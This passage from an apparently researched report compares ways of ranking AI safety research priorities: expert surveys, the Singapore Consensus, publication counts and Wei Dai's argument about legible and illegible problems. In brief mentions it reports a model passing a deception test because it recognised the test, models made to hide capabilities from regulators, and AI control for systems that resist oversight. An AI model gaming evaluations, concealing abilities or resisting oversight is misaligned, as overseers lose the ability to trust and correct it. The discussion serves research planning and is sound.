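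| Decision theory and rational agency | MIRI's agent foundations | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Agents that reason about themselves as part of the world | MIRI's agent foundations | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Tracing features and circuits inside a network | Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Ten or 11 people rated each of MIRI's two low-ranked subjects, more than rated any of the top three. The low rankings don't show that the theory would fail to help if someone finished it. The tractability question covered only the next two years, and even MIRI no longer expected to finish in time.

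The results for interpretability suggest that opinion was already shifting. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held for the research nonprofit FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests that examine a model from the outside, and governance. A year later, the survey's respondents were sharply divided about tracing features and circuits, but they agreed that checking and applying interpretability methods was promising and ranked it 13th. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change that December. The interviews and the survey involved different people and questions, so comparing them can't prove that anyone changed their mind.

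The interviews also show how much an expert consensus depends on who takes part. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. Interviewees did not agree on what mistakes the field had made when McLean asked them. Some said it had relied too much on theory or had ignored policy for too long, while others objected to the campaign for a pause. A handful objected to the interview project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would have an impact.

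A ranking by averages also hides disagreement that may matter to a funder. If half the experts rate an area 5 and half rate it 1, it gets the same average as an area that everyone rates 3. The first may be the better bet, since a funder can pay the people who believe in it and stop if they make no progress. The area that divided respondents most, designing AI systems whose safety people could prove mathematically, came 45th. O'Brien and colleagues gave as one example work by Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero later received a grant from UK AISI's Alignment Project. That grant makes more sense as a bet on a disputed idea than as a response to the average score.

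### Consensus without a ranking

Governments and companies have tried to agree on research priorities through the Singapore Consensus, which began at a meeting of scientists in April 2025. Its first edition grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), the second edition, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

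The new edition added a fourth group, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This group includes work such as fixing software vulnerabilities faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The edition also says more about models that anyone can download, which were then an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. It added a concern that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so researchers need ways to check that the supervising systems work.

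Many of these priorities match the survey's top areas, including tests for biological and cyber misuse and for deception. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because Chinese companies and several governments took part in the Consensus, while mostly academics and nonprofit staff answered the survey. But the organisers of the Consensus drew on existing reports and revised the text until participants broadly agreed. They also looked for research that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves. This is a good way to find projects on which rivals can cooperate, but it gives a funder little help in choosing between dozens of priorities, since nobody had to say which ones to drop.

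Casper and Mindermann distinguish between missing knowledge and a failure to use it. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material fairly mature, and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't remove. They also say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In such cases, even a perfect ranking of research areas would lead to the wrong remedy, because the problem is a lack of incentives to apply what researchers already know.

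*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 subfields that should get significantly more resources. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Respondents may have thought that technical research already received a reasonable share of resources, so the result doesn't mean they considered it unimportant.

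Attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. If they were right, the 2025 survey asked about the wrong resource, since $10 million achieves little in an area where nobody suitable is free to spend it. But the two shortages are hard to separate. Five of the survey's respondents said the main bottleneck in their area was a lack of money to hire the best people.

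In the online discussion, one critic complained that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle, given them influential memos to read, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic thought that circle accounted for perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees had decided by vote which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic named five groups, including MIRI and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

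The leaders also disagreed about spending, and averaging their answers would not resolve the disagreement. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Their advice about research therefore depends partly on forecasts that have already proved unreliable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts about risks rather than research areas. A funder who knew which risk was worst would still have to work out whether any research could reduce it.

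### What counts of papers can show

Publications are evidence of what researchers do, whatever they say in surveys. Among papers on testing AI models, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 on testing for particular capabilities or tendencies, 13 on how well models act by themselves, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction, and 5 on progress towards general intelligence.

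Weapons tests ranked second for promise in the survey but have only six papers. Companies run many such tests before they release a model, and several have said that their results no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details. A small number of papers could therefore mean that few people work on a subject or that many work on it privately.

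Counting agendas raises a similar difficulty, because an agenda can be one person's project or the work of hundreds. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches agendas to a list of basic alignment problems, connecting 24 with the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 with corrigibility. The 6 could still involve more work than the 24 if large teams pursue them. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) calls for a live database of how many people work on each approach and how much time they spend on it, because its author could find none.

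The review's coverage has also grown, from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, both because its compilers searched harder and because the field was bigger. After a researcher from the previous year's list commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) that their work was missing, the compilers put the section back. Small, unusual agendas are the easiest to overlook, but they are the most important to find when looking for neglected work.

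The histories of some of the areas in *Expert Survey* give a partial picture of how companies, universities and nonprofits divide the work, which counts by subject don't show. The large AI companies and a few outside bodies, such as METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, do most of the testing for dangerous capabilities. Academics have proposed many of the methods for monitoring agents. The nonprofit Redwood Research used money from Open Philanthropy and other donors to develop AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it resists oversight. Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI later endorsed the idea. If companies now publish most of the papers on a method like this, a count by subject will show their output but not the nonprofit's role in making the method respectable.

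Incentives can help to predict where company research will fall short. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want its model to look less capable than it is to meet a regulator's standard. It then has little reason to pay for research that exposes hidden abilities. Anthropic has published some of this research anyway, so incentives do not fully determine what companies study. They are still a better guide for an outside funder than a low paper count, because they help to predict whether the gap will close without help.

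### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Surveys and counts both cover only problems that people have recognised. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, thinks the most widely recognised problems may be the wrong ones to work on. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they would probably hold back a system until it was solved. An illegible problem is too obscure, or too far outside their usual way of thinking, to make them delay a release. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

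Whether outside help with a visible problem makes a system's release safer can depend on whether it brings the release forward. Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved a visible problem, which would take until 2030 on its own or until 2028 with outside help. Researchers need until 2029 to solve a hidden problem that is just as dangerous. With outside help, the company releases the system a year before the hidden problem is solved. But if competition would make the company release in 2028 anyway, outside help leaves the system with one dangerous flaw instead of two.

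Dai concludes that the most valuable work is to make hidden problems visible, which would be almost as good as solving them. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* gives examples, including that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for alignment research, and that advanced AI could coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the related worry that the wisdom of AI systems will lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

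In many replies, commenters disputed the assumption that leaders will wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training over safety concerns in 2026, which gives Dai's answer some support. But OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted only two weeks, which gives researchers little extra time to work on problems that nobody has yet described clearly.

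Another objection is that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can start on a hidden one. In a version that Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, work on aligning current models, such as RLHF, may build the knowledge needed to align much more capable ones. One commenter thought that RLHF had instead made the hidden problems worse. They may both be right, since researchers can learn a great deal from a training method that also makes models look better than they are.

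A sceptic suspected that many entries on any list of neglected problems would be neglected for good reason. The sceptic also said that Dai's advice might draw scarce researchers away from urgent work, and thought most of the philosophical questions could wait until after people had built AGI, provided it let them correct it. Dai worries about who would do the correcting. Others expected problems to become obvious as AI grew more capable, and thought researchers should prepare solutions for the ones that companies will notice later. They disagreed with Dai mostly about which problems those are.

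If Dai is right, agreement among experts could be a warning sign. One reader said the argument had slightly reduced their interest in protecting against chemical and biological threats from AI, an area the survey ranked second. But experts and decision-makers are different people. Only one respondent to the 2025 survey worked mainly for a government, and researchers may agree about a danger for years before a chief executive takes it seriously. High agreement shows that experts can see a problem, but a funder would have to ask separately whether that problem would stop a company from releasing a model.

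The kind of research the survey's respondents favoured most also fits Dai's advice. Although a test for deception doesn't stop a model from deceiving people, it can show company leaders a problem they would otherwise have missed. But if a model passes only because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a company that trusts the result loses a reason to wait without having fixed any problem.

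A funder could use expert rankings to allocate part of its budget and reserve some money for areas that experts disagree about sharply or that the rankings omit. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested 16 research directions that were not among its 105 areas, so the ranking does not cover them.
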